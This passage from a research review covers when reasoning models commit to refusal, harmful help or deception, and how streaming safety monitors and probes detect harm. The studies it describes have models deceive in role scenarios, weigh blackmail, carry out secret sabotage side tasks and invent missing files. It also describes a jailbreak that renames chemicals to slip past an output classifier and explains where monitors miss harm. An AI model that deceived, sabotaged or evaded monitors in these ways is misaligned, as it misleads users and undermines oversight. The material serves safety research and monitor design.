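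The dataset contains only chains that earlier annotators had judged harmful or partly harmful, so it can't be used to estimate how often a chain with the same opening would have ended in a refusal. Some labels also depend on later text. A remark that something is illegal is labeled a real warning if a refusal follows and an empty disclaimer if instructions follow, so a monitor reading the text as it is generated can't always distinguish the two. Existing detectors separated harmful from safe sentences well, with linear probes scoring above 0.85 on F1 averaged over the classes, but scores fell to about 0.5 or lower with all 16 labels. A small Llama model fine-tuned on the dataset reached 0.64.

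*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) counted how often the reasoning of four models turned from harmful back to safe. On most prompts the reasoning stayed largely safe throughout, and when it did become harmful, it usually stayed harmful.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Prompts | Method | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mixed outcomes only | Resampling the reasoning and reply | Often the first sentence |
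| Yamaguchi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Mixed outcomes only | Resampling the reasoning and reply | Gradually |
| Ri and colleagues | Four, including GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful and harmless | Probe, replies from cut chains | First token, little change after 20% |
| Chan and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Harmful | Probe trained on forced replies | Gradually, reliable from about half |
| *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* | Seven | Harmful and harmless | Pooled probe | Gradually |
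| Yin and colleagues | Several, including the R1 distillations | Harmful | Refusal probe | Last tokens |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | R1 distillations | Harmful | Comparison with chat models | First token |

The two results for GPT-OSS-20B probably differ because the studies used different prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only prompts with mixed outcomes, which their own data suggest are a small minority for this model. In a broader set like that of Ri and colleagues, the prompt would settle most outcomes, so the average would change little during the reasoning even if the remaining outcomes were settled gradually.

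The method matters too, because three studies found three different patterns in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Only resampling that lets the reasoning continue estimates the outcome probability pₜ. If the probability of compliance is already close to 1 after the first sentence, a later fall in the refusal score can't have settled the outcome. The cliff may still matter for other chains. In this model, replies that shared a complete chain still had an average standard deviation of 0.108. Some of that variation came from how specific or convincing the compliant replies were, but some chains probably left the choice open until the reply. Resampling just before and just after the cliff would directly test whether it matters, but none of these studies did this.

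Forcing a reply early can also make compliance seem to settle later than it does. Yin and colleagues got more refusals when they cut the reasoning short, so a chain that would nearly always have ended in compliance may produce a refusal when cut early. A probe trained on labels from these forced replies will learn to predict that refusal.

Averaging can turn sudden changes into a gradual curve. Suppose every chain settles in a single sentence, which is equally likely to come anywhere in the chain. The share of settled chains then rises in a straight line, and a probe's accuracy might too, even though no single chain changes gradually. The straight line Chan and colleagues found is compatible with this. Yamaguchi and colleagues also published curves for individual GPT-OSS-20B chains, and these do shift gradually, but they cover only three prompts, with ten continuations at each point.

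The effect of training is the hardest to isolate. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models copy the form of deliberation without its function, which would explain why their first sentences matter so much. But the two models they resampled also differ in size, model family and safety training, and were tested on different sets of 32 prompts. They did not resample the chains of Qwen3-8B, another distilled model, sentence by sentence. A cleaner test would train one copy of a base model by distillation and another by reinforcement learning, then resample both on the same prompts.

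## When a reasoning model settles on deceiving

After a harmful request, an observer can expect either a refusal or harmful help, but deception can follow an ordinary question, such as one about a used car, and the words alone may not reveal it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Researchers trained one of them to have that goal, so its denial is a lie and the other's is true, but a reader can't tell which is which from the replies.

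Reading a model's reasoning can help predict whether it will deceive, but not always before it states its choice. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work, and asked them to reason before recommending the honest or the deceptive option. They cut off chains of thought from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model just before the choice became explicit, after about 1,000 of 1,240 words on average. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the recommendation from the remaining text, and was right for 97% of the chains that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception.

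Gemini did better than guessing, although Yuan and colleagues call the second figure no better than chance. It labeled only 3% of the honest traces deceptive, so about 95% of its "deceptive" labels in their balanced sample were right. But it missed nearly half of the deceptive traces. The traces often read like even-handed lists of pros and cons.

### Five situations in which deceiving pays

Finding where in its reasoning a model settles on deceiving requires labelling a huge number of continuations, and human judgements of deception are unreliable. Merrill and Srivastava therefore built five situations in which software can label each continuation by the action the model chooses.

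| Situation | What only the model knows | What counts as deception |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Its own hand | Playing a card that doesn't match the announced rank |
| Maze guide | The whole map | Recommending a step that is not on a shortest path |
| Investment adviser | Returns, risks and commissions | Recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest return and highest risk |
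| Used-car sale | The car's defects | Concealing the defect the buyer asks about |
| Job offer | Its other offers | Claiming a better offer than it has |

No prompt tells the model to deceive, but some nearly do. In the maze prompt, the guide's goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer. The job candidate chooses from three actions, including claiming a higher offer. The results therefore concern deception that fits the model's assigned role, which may arise differently from deception that goes against its instructions.

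The four models were GPT-OSS-20B and three R1 distillations with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each model in each situation, Merrill and Srivastava collected about 2,500 pairs of traces, or 100,000 traces in all. Each pair had one honest and one deceptive trace from the same starting state.

### Searching for the sentence

Their method builds on *Thought Anchors*, which sampled 100 continuations from every sentence of 20 mathematics traces. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first heads towards 20, because each of the five digits takes up to four binary digits. The chance of the correct answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. Across the traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answer more than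 those that carried out calculations.

Macar and colleagues found something similar in their blackmail scenario, where planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose an affair, had the largest effect on the outcome. Statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, and they disappeared for good after one to four rounds of resampling. So a stated motive is a poor guide to where the outcome changes.

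Resampling every sentence of 100,000 traces would take too much computation, so Merrill and Srivastava use a binary search. In a deceptive trace of 64 sentences, for example, the software cuts the trace after sentence 32 and draws 50 continuations. If more than half are deceptive, it tries sentence 16 next, and otherwise sentence 48. After about six cuts, it reaches a sentence where the deception rate first seems to pass 0.5. It then picks the two neighbouring cuts with the largest rise in deception rate between them, tests the point halfway, and repeats this step eight times. This gives 14 or 15 measured cuts per trace. Even so, the work used about 24 graphics processors for six weeks.

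The search can miss changes in the rate. If the rate passes 0.5, falls back and passes it again, the search may find only the later crossing. A rise and a fall between two cuts also cancel out, so the software does not search between them.

### How often one sentence makes the difference

Commitment junctures can be deceptive, raising the probability of deception by more than 0.3, or honest, lowering it by as much.

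| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Average position of the first one | Honest traces with an honest juncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

In deceptive traces that have a juncture, the first one comes on average 57% to 67% of the way through. Merrill and Srivastava describe this as late, though the tendency is modest, since junctures scattered at random would average 50%. The average also varies by situation, from 47.5% for GPT-OSS-20B selling a car to 80.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answering a job offer.

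Forced answers also suggest that models settle on deception later than on honesty. Yuan and colleagues made a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The stretches in which it kept choosing deception were shorter than the honest ones, even when it finally chose deception. They looked only at traces in which reasoning had changed the model's initial answer.

They also found that deceptive answers were more likely than honest ones to flip when the model reasoned again from scratch, and concluded that deception is an inherently unstable state. Base rates alone could produce that difference. If the model had an 80% chance of answering each dilemma honestly, new attempts would flip 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones.

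### Traces without a juncture

In three of the four models, most deceptive traces have no juncture. Deceptive junctures become rarer down the table and honest ones become more common, which suggests one reason. Both traces in a pair start from the same prompt and therefore from the same p₀. If p₀ is 0.8, the deceptive trace can rise by only 0.2, so it can't jump by more than 0.3 unless it falls first, while the honest trace has to fall by 0.8. If p₀ is 0.2, the honest trace has little room to move.

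GPT-OSS-20B therefore probably leaned towards deception from the start in many of these pairs, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B towards honesty. The most lopsided cases fit this explanation. As an investment adviser, GPT-OSS-20B had junctures in 2.2% of its deceptive traces and 78.6% of its honest ones. As a maze guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had them in 81.8% of its deceptive traces and 1.6% of its honest ones. If this is right, many of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces lack a juncture because the prompt had already made deception likely. It should be possible to check this with the released data.

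The probability can also climb in small steps. In Macar and colleagues' experiment with misleading hints, the hint's influence usually built up gradually. The hint made the word "Wait", which often introduces a second look at an earlier step, 30% less frequent in the reasoning. Skipping one check may have little effect, but skipping several can change the answer.

A third possibility is that the model was almost certain to write the decisive sentence. Suppose the model writes a certain sentence 90% of the time, and the probability of deception is 0.9 after that sentence and 0.1 after any alternative. The probability before the sentence is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Writing the sentence raises this by only 0.08, far below the threshold, even though replacing it would lower the probability to 0.1. *Thought Anchors* deals with this by comparing the original sentence only with resampled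 sentences that differ in meaning. Merrill and Srivastava's measure includes all resamples, so it misses sentences like this one.

The threshold excludes many changes, since roughly two thirds of those above 0.1 are between 0.1 and 0.2. A trace can climb from 0.05 to 0.95 in four equal steps without having a juncture, and a trace with a juncture may still be far from determined. The share of traces with a juncture therefore doesn't measure how often deception becomes determined at an identifiable sentence.

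### What the labels can show

The maze label can count honest mistakes as deception. The prompt lists the shortest directions, so a guide that recommends a different direction contradicts information it has, but a small model may lose track of that list while reasoning. The overall result doesn't depend on the maze, though. Without it, the share of deceptive traces with a juncture would range from about 16% to 52% instead of 16% to 58%.

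A deeper problem affects all five labels. A method that looks only at outputs can find deception, and a juncture, when nothing in the system has decided to deceive anyone. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it says it will trade on inside information and one to decide whether it says it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of its outputs, the system says it will trade and hide it, so the method would call those outputs deceitful. The probability of deception starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 if the first coin lands on trading, and rises to 1 if the second lands on hiding it. The method would count the last rise as a juncture because 0.5 is well above the threshold.

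Junctures in real traces usually make sense to people. Adding the juncture sentence to excerpts raised the share that readers judged deceptive from 26% to 79%. In a second test, paid online workers looked for the sentence where the decision became clear. They saw no clear decision in 34.2% of responses, but when they chose a sentence, the majority choice matched the computed juncture 96.8% of the time.

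All the excerpts came from traces that ended in deception, so the test doesn't measure how often people would wrongly accuse an honest model of deceiving. The workers could also read the model's private reasoning. In one maze trace, the juncture is "choosing RIGHT seems reasonable", which sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the map or the guide's earlier thoughts about delaying the explorer.

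### Recognising a juncture automatically

In Merrill and Srivastava's tests on unfamiliar situations, classifiers based on word counts performed near chance because the words that indicate deception vary by situation, such as "commission" for the adviser and "conceal" for the car seller. Classifiers based on hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.645 to 0.714.

A third kind used attention, the weights that determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. One of its main measures is

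G = a_current / (a_current + a_earlier)

where a_current is the average attention per token from the end of the sentence to that same sentence, and a_earlier is the average to the text before it. Changes in such measures from one sentence to the next were among the most useful signals. Attention measures alone gave AUROCs of 0.641 to 0.729, and adding compressed hidden states raised the best result to 0.755. The text baselines only counted words and short phrases, so the comparison doesn't show that a language model reading the same trace would do worse.

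An AUROC near 0.7 is worth little when junctures are rare. Take 1,000 deceptive traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which average 44 sentences each. If the 16% with a juncture have one apiece, there are 160 junctures among 44,000 sentences, or one in 275. The combined classifier's AUROC for this model is 0.708. Suppose its scores for junctures and for other sentences follow bell curves of equal width. With a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary sentences, it would catch about 19% of the junctures:

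| | Sentences | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Junctures | 160 | about 31 |
| Other sentences | about 43,900 | about 2,200 |

About one alarm in 70 would be right, and each trace would set off two false alarms on average. If only one trace in ten were deceptive, about one alarm in 700 would be right, because the honest traces would set off false alarms too. Real performance could differ, because the measured cuts cluster around the sharpest changes and may be harder to tell apart than ordinary sentences.

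The classifier also gives its score only after processing the juncture sentence, so it detects a juncture rather than predicting it. This can still be useful because, on average, a third or more of the reasoning remains.

### Changing what happens at the juncture

Merrill and Srivastava looked for a cause inside the model. They paired the deceptive sentence that followed a juncture with an honest one that the model had also produced from the same preceding text. While the model processed the deceptive sentence, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those from the honest sentence, and measured how much this lowered the probability of each token in the deceptive sentence.

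The researchers chose the heads using only the card game. Depending on the model, 8 to 128 heads (0.8% to 8.3% of the total) were enough. Replacing these heads' outputs lowered the average token probability by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other situations. Randomly chosen heads had a much smaller effect.

The stricter control replaced the same heads' outputs with those from unrelated deceptive sentences. In GPT-OSS-20B, this lowered the probability by 69.1% outside the card game, compared with 77.3% for the honest outputs, so most of the effect there seems to come from disruption. The evidence is stronger for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the figures were 18.7% and 52.8%. The measure also tracks only one exact sentence. Halving the probability of every token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model may write another with the same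 meaning.

The researchers also steered the model and measured how often it deceived. They took ten points just before a juncture in each situation, all with high deception rates, and pushed the selected heads of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B towards honesty for the next 50 tokens. The average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this as a lower bound on what steering could do, because the model could return to deception after the push ended. The drop shows that these outcomes were still open, but that was already clear from the 63% rate without steering.

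### Deception probes and timing

Most work on deception probes is about judging whether a finished statement or action is deceptive. In *Telling FIBS*, a large recent example, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After every tool call, the software adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe separated sabotage from other steps with an AUROC of 0.987, on models far larger than those Merrill and Srivastava studied.

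This test measures recognition of sabotage that has already begun, because steps count as sabotage only from the first one that serves the side task. An earlier warning would count as a false alarm, even though the agent has its secret instructions from the beginning and the sabotage may be close to determined before that step. Comparing the early steps of these runs with those of honest runs would measure advance warning, although a probe might succeed just by detecting the secret instructions.

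*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) does find an early signal when a prompt tells a model to lie. Possible lies, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", appear in the model's middle and later layers at the template tokens before the reply. Since the prompt already calls for a lie, the signal is about which lie the model will tell. Such results may not carry over to other kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Probes matched to a particular type of deception did better than a single general one.

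*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to measure timing. The researchers gave agents based on Qwen3-14B tasks with a broken tool or a missing file. An agent could report the problem honestly or act deceptively, for example by inventing the file or the result. For each run, the researchers found the first step that showed whether the agent was being honest or deceptive, and gave their detector only the hidden states from earlier steps. The detector's AUROC was 0.894 with all of those earlier steps and 0.904 without the last seven. With only the first step of a run, its AUROC averaged 0.512, rising to 0.800 with the first ten.

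These figures show when deception becomes predictable, which may not be when it becomes determined. The agents ran at temperature zero, so the task and the tools' responses fixed each outcome from the start, apart from rounding differences. The honest and deceptive runs therefore came largely from different tasks, and the detector may have learned which tasks lead to deception, although its training included a penalty to stop it from relying on the five broad task types. The tests at different distances may also cover different runs, because runs with seven or fewer earlier steps have none left after the last seven are removed.

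Li and colleagues then steered the runs that their detector flagged towards honesty. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. The detector had also flagged 48 honest runs by mistake, and steering made 13 of them deceptive.

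## How early streaming monitors detect harm

When readers see each word as the model writes it, a check on the finished text comes too late to prevent harm. A streaming monitor scores the text after every token or every few tokens, and the service can stop the reply when the score crosses a threshold. A correct early alarm gives the service lead time, which is the amount of text or time left before the harm reaches anyone.

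How early a monitor can flag harm depends first on its training labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to poison themselves with a common gas. The first of the model's four sentences only lists things that give off the gas, as a safety leaflet might. The second starts to answer the question, and human annotators marked it as the point where the reply becomes unsafe. Someone training a monitor on this reply would label the first sentence safe if labels describe the text so far, but unsafe if they describe the whole reply.

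A monitor can be trained by giving every token of a reply the reply's final label, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The score that minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss after t tokens is then the outcome probability pₜ, as estimated from the training data. If 70% of the replies to some kind of prompt end in harm, the ideal monitor outputs 0.7 before the reply begins. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all of these replies immediately, including the 30% that would have ended safely. ProbGuard is trained explicitly to predict pₜ, using sampled continuations.

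A monitor trained to recognise harm in the text generated so far should score near 0 until harm appears, so any earlier warning is a mistake. In practice, most training schemes mix this target with predicting whether harm will appear later.

### Labelling harmful words

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 replies with a label for every word. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or safe. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful and skipped function words such as prepositions. The rule is crude, since even a word like "kitchen" counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence. The researchers had also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of models with and without safety training,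 but neither method gave reasonable labels.

Their monitor, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), is a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that scores each new token. During training, a second classifier scores the whole reply, and an extra loss term ties the two together:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_reply + c_reply × c_max)

Here c_reply is the score for the whole reply and c_max is the highest score of any token in it. If c_reply is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.2, the term is 1.27. If one token reaches 0.9, the term falls to 0.09. This trains the monitor to give a high score to at least one token in a harmful reply. The term doesn't specify which token, so it can also raise the score of a word that comes before the harm. Li, Sheng and colleagues want this effect because the token scores then partly reflect how the reply will end.

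The service stops the reply once the monitor has flagged k tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increases the share of alarms that are correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowers the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%.

On average, SCM stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens, and it stopped about half of them within the first 10%. A monitor that only recognised harmful text, without predicting it, could stop many replies about as early, because their harmful content starts near the beginning. The average harmful reply has 21 sentences, and 46% of the sentences in harmful replies are harmful. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first one would typically be the second sentence of the reply, about a tenth of the way in.

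The prompt alone also often indicates whether a reply is harmful. Of the 12,837 harmful replies in FineHarm, 12,677 answer a harmful prompt, while most of the safe replies answer a harmless one. The first row of this table shows how well flagging every harmful prompt would work, without looking at the replies. The other rows show the published results for two 7-billion-parameter monitors on held-out data.

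| Method | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every harmful prompt | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Classifier trained on whole replies, run on partial ones | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| SCM | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The classifier in the second row has almost exactly the same error rates as the prompt rule. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the classifier flagged harmful prompts even when little text followed them.

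SCM clearly does more than this, because it flagged at most about 6% of safe replies to harmful prompts, even if all of its false alarms were on those replies. But many of these safe replies are probably refusals, which a monitor can recognize from their opening words. They average 163 words, compared with 416 for harmful replies to such prompts. A monitor could also partly learn the style of one Llama model without safety training, which produced about 40% of the harmful replies before filtering and none of the safe ones.

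### Sampling continuations to place the label

Zhao and colleagues used continuation sampling to find where a reply becomes unsafe. They started with replies already labeled unsafe or "controversial" (forbidden by only some policies). They cut each reply after every token and had several language models continue from each cut. A token passed the first test if at least 85% of the resulting replies were unsafe or controversial. The researchers chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations.

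With a harmful prompt, the share of unsafe continuations can exceed 85% before the reply contains anything harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which a 235-billion-parameter model classified the text so far as safe or unsafe without predicting what would follow. The first token flagged by both tests marks the boundary. Every token before it is labeled safe, and every token from there on gets the label of the whole reply.

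The label requires the harm to be both present and likely to continue. By design, the second test removes most of the foresight a monitor would have learned from the first. Other models wrote the continuations, so the 85% isn't the monitored model's outcome probability.

The resulting monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe, which filters out isolated errors. To measure its timing, Zhao and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence in each test reply, since people rarely agree on a single token. The first token the monitor flagged was in the marked sentence in about 86% of 813 replies. An alarm in that sentence gives no warning before the harm begins, but it can block most of what follows.

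The monitor did worse on outputs that included the model's chain of thought. In 569 of these outputs, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The researchers had dropped the examples on which annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to time.

Streaming costs a little accuracy. On seven sets of English replies, the version with 4 billion parameters had an average F1 of 81.8%, compared with 83.7% for a sister model that reads complete replies. It saves a lot of computation compared with running an ordinary guard model again and again. A guard that rereads the reply every 32 tokens has to process

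32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 16,896 tokens

for a reply of 1,024 tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once. A guard that rereads everything at the end of each sentence has the same problem, unless it stores its earlier computations.

### Labels for whole replies only

Both of these schemes need a label for every token. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, use only the label of the whole reply, plus an assumption about timing. Kelp is a small network that reads the hidden states of the model it protects and keeps a running summary of the evidence. In training, the first ten tokens of every reply count as safe, and the last ten get the reply's label. For the rest, the loss only discourages erratic scores:

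L = L_ends + λ₁ × mean|sₜ − sₜ₋₁| + λ₂ × mean(max(0, sₜ₋₁ − sₜ))

L_ends is the ordinary classification loss on those first and last tokens, and sₜ is the harm score at token t. The second term penalises every change in the score, and the third penalises falls. In a harmful reply, the score should therefore start low, rise once and stay high. The network must learn where the rise belongs. Labelling the first ten tokens safe discourages alarms based on the prompt alone, but the loss does not prevent such alarms a few tokens later.

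The timing assumption makes Kelp much more accurate when one flagged token is enough to classify a whole reply as harmful. Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp on replies that Qwen3-8B wrote to prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset. Under the one-token rule, Kelp's F1 was 0.51 without the assumption and 0.83 with it. When Kelp judged each reply by its last token instead, its F1 was 0.84 without the assumption and 0.85 with it.

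The gap arises because a monitor can raise a false alarm at every token. If it wrongly flags one token in a thousand and its errors are independent, it will flag 39% of safe replies that are 500 tokens long. The relevant measure is therefore the sequence-level false-positive rate, the share of safe replies that trigger at least one alarm. Kelp's smoother scores seem to help mainly by avoiding false alarms. F1 doesn't measure whether correct alarms come earlier.

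Kelp also has a step that projects the latest change in its summary forward, to anticipate rising risk. When the monitor is in use, this step adds only 1/2048 of the change, so it can't anticipate much.

Kelp has 20 million parameters and adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token, or 1.9% of generation time. On FineHarm, its F1 averaged over harmful and safe replies was 97.6%, against 97.5% for SCM, even though Kelp used none of the word labels. These expensive labels may therefore be unnecessary for deciding whether to stop a reply, even if they help in deciding when to stop it.

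Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, don't train a classifier at all. They take an existing guard model that judges complete text and look inside it with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each example in a set of safe and unsafe conversations, they record the highest value that each feature reaches. Feature j then gets the score

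s_j = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (SD in unsafe + SD in safe)

If a feature averages 2.0 in unsafe examples and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25, its score is 2. The monitor keeps the features with the highest scores, typically 32. At each new token it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the sum crosses a threshold.

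The method needs no new labels, but a service has to run the guard model alongside the chat model, and someone has to train the autoencoder. According to the abstract, the method uses publicly available autoencoders, but for the main experiments the researchers trained one on a Qwen3Guard model with 8 billion parameters.

NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3% on three sets of replies, compared with 77.0% for the best rival streaming monitor. The whole advantage comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8% and the rival scored 63.7%. On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard scored 3.4 points lower than the rival.

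In a test of alarm timing, annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies chosen because the unsafe passages were easy to locate. NExT-Guard's alarms were distributed over the replies much like the human marks. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM fired systematically earlier, with many alarms near the start of the reply. A monitor that is early on some replies and late on others can produce the same distribution as the human marks, so the similarity doesn't guarantee that NExT-Guard's alarms matched the marks in individual replies.

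Fang, Chen and colleagues attribute the early alarms to isolated keywords, but the prompt or a correct forecast of harm could also trigger them. Early alarms are compatible with the 86% that Zhao and colleagues measured, because an alarm can come before the first unsafe token and still be in the right sentence.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a language model that Anthropic trained to estimate, at every token, whether the complete reply would be harmful. Its training data was generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, with a focus on weapons of mass destruction. A separate classifier screened the prompts. Together, the two classifiers increased the compute needed to run the monitored model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

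The output classifier read the reply without the prompt, so a harmful prompt could not trigger it directly. But it could miss replies that look harmless by themselves. For example, an attacker can ask the model to replace the names of chemicals with those of food flavourings, and then translate the answer back.

For this reason, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published a year later, replaces the output classifier with an exchange classifier that evaluates the reply in the context of the conversation. Running this classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so in the final system a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. Probes on the model's hidden states do part of the classification. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier on everything, and it refuses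 0.05% of production traffic.

The change makes the monitor harder to fool but its early alarms harder to interpret, because a classifier that sees a harmful prompt can give a high score before the reply contains anything harmful. The probes' training partly counteracts this by giving most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. A low score on a bland opening therefore incurs little penalty, even if the reply turns harmful later, which moves the training target partly back towards recognising harm already present. The main results of both papers cover resistance to jailbreaks, refusals and cost, but not how far ahead of harmful text the alarms come.

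### Probes and text monitors on the same replies

These studies' figures are hard to compare because the studies use different replies and define "early" differently. Guan and colleagues ran six monitors on the same replies from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The prompts used two jailbreaks, a role-play and an instruction not to refuse. Each monitor scored the text every 32 characters. The test set had 346 harmful replies and 172 safe ones.

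The two monitors that read text were Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned on complete replies. The other four were probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote the replies, and they differed in how they combined tokens. The rolling probe, for instance, averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time and took the highest average so far.

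| Monitor | Harmful replies caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe replies flagged | Operations per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 3.4 trillion |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 7.0 trillion |
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% | 4.5 million |
| Mean probe | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% | 2.3 million |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% | 9.1 million |
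| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% | 10,000 |

The position is a percentage of the reply's length, and the median covers only the replies that a monitor caught. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected harm earliest and missed the fewest harmful replies. The rolling probe caught nearly as many and raised fewer false alarms, with little more than a millionth of the computation. It needs so little only when it can reuse hidden states that the chat model has already computed, and a service that has to run the text through a second large model to get them loses this advantage.

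Accuracy on complete replies is a poor guide to how well a monitor will work during generation. The two text monitors had almost the same AUROC on complete replies, 0.996 and 0.995, but the fine-tuned one caught little more than half of the harmful replies in the streaming test. It was trained only on complete replies, so its scores for partial ones were probably erratic. Guan and colleagues set each threshold from the highest score that a safe reply reached at any point, so a few spikes in safe replies can raise the threshold enough that the monitor misses many harmful ones.

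The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they correspond to just 10 safe replies for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 3 for the rolling probe, and the researchers set the thresholds using only 28 safe replies.

### Reacting to the prompt or foreseeing the reply

In a 400-token reply, 3.4% is about 14 tokens. That is hardly enough for usable instructions, so Qwen3Guard-Stream must often be responding to something else.

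The monitor's likeliest cue is a harmful request followed by a compliant opening. The request alone can't be the cue, because all of the replies in this test answered jailbreak prompts and the monitor did not flag 94% of the safe ones. A model that goes along with the role-play probably starts in character, while one that refuses starts with an apology. The prefilling experiments suggest that a compliant opening may already make harm very likely, so the alarm can be justified. But the monitor can raise it without being able to predict what the rest of the reply will contain.

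Guan and colleagues also ran their monitors on replies from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The fine-tuned text monitor raised an alarm on the prompt alone, before the first word of the reply, in 62% of the harmful cases. Its median alarm position was 0%, the earliest possible, but it also flagged 26% of the safe replies.

As Guan and colleagues point out, an alarm's position in the reply doesn't show whether it came before the harmful content. It also doesn't show whether the outcome was already determined when the alarm was raised. Testing that would require sampling continuations from that point.

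One of their experiments comes much closer to testing whether monitors can predict harm before it appears. It uses 1,250 outputs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, and the monitors must score each output after the chain of thought but before the reply. For 82 of the prompts, some outputs ended in harm and others ended safely, so the experiment can also test whether monitors predict which outputs from the same prompt will be harmful.

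| What the monitor reads | Monitor | AUROC, all outputs | AUROC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Hidden states for prompt and reasoning | Rolling probe | 0.696 | 0.597 |
| Text of prompt and reasoning | Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.672 | 0.708 |
| Text of prompt and reasoning | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.649 | 0.798 |

The rolling probe's score of 0.696 is far below the 0.971 it scored on complete replies from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Part of the drop comes from testing it on a different model's text. The probe reads the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the researchers had to run the smaller reasoning model's text through Qwen, and the probe had been trained on prompts and replies, not chains of thought. In a separate test on the same reasoning model that included the replies, the probe scored 0.887. The remaining drop to 0.696 is roughly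 what the probe loses when it has to predict the reply instead of reading it, although the two tests used different samples.

The prompts didn't improve the scores either, as the first row shows, although they improve every score in many other evaluations. Some of these outcomes may also have been undetermined when the reasoning ended, and without continuation sampling we can't tell how much of the shortfall this explains.

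At its working threshold, the rolling probe caught 25% of the outputs that led to harmful replies and flagged 4% of the others. This detection rate is somewhat useful for a warning before the first visible word, but it is far below the 91% in the streaming test.

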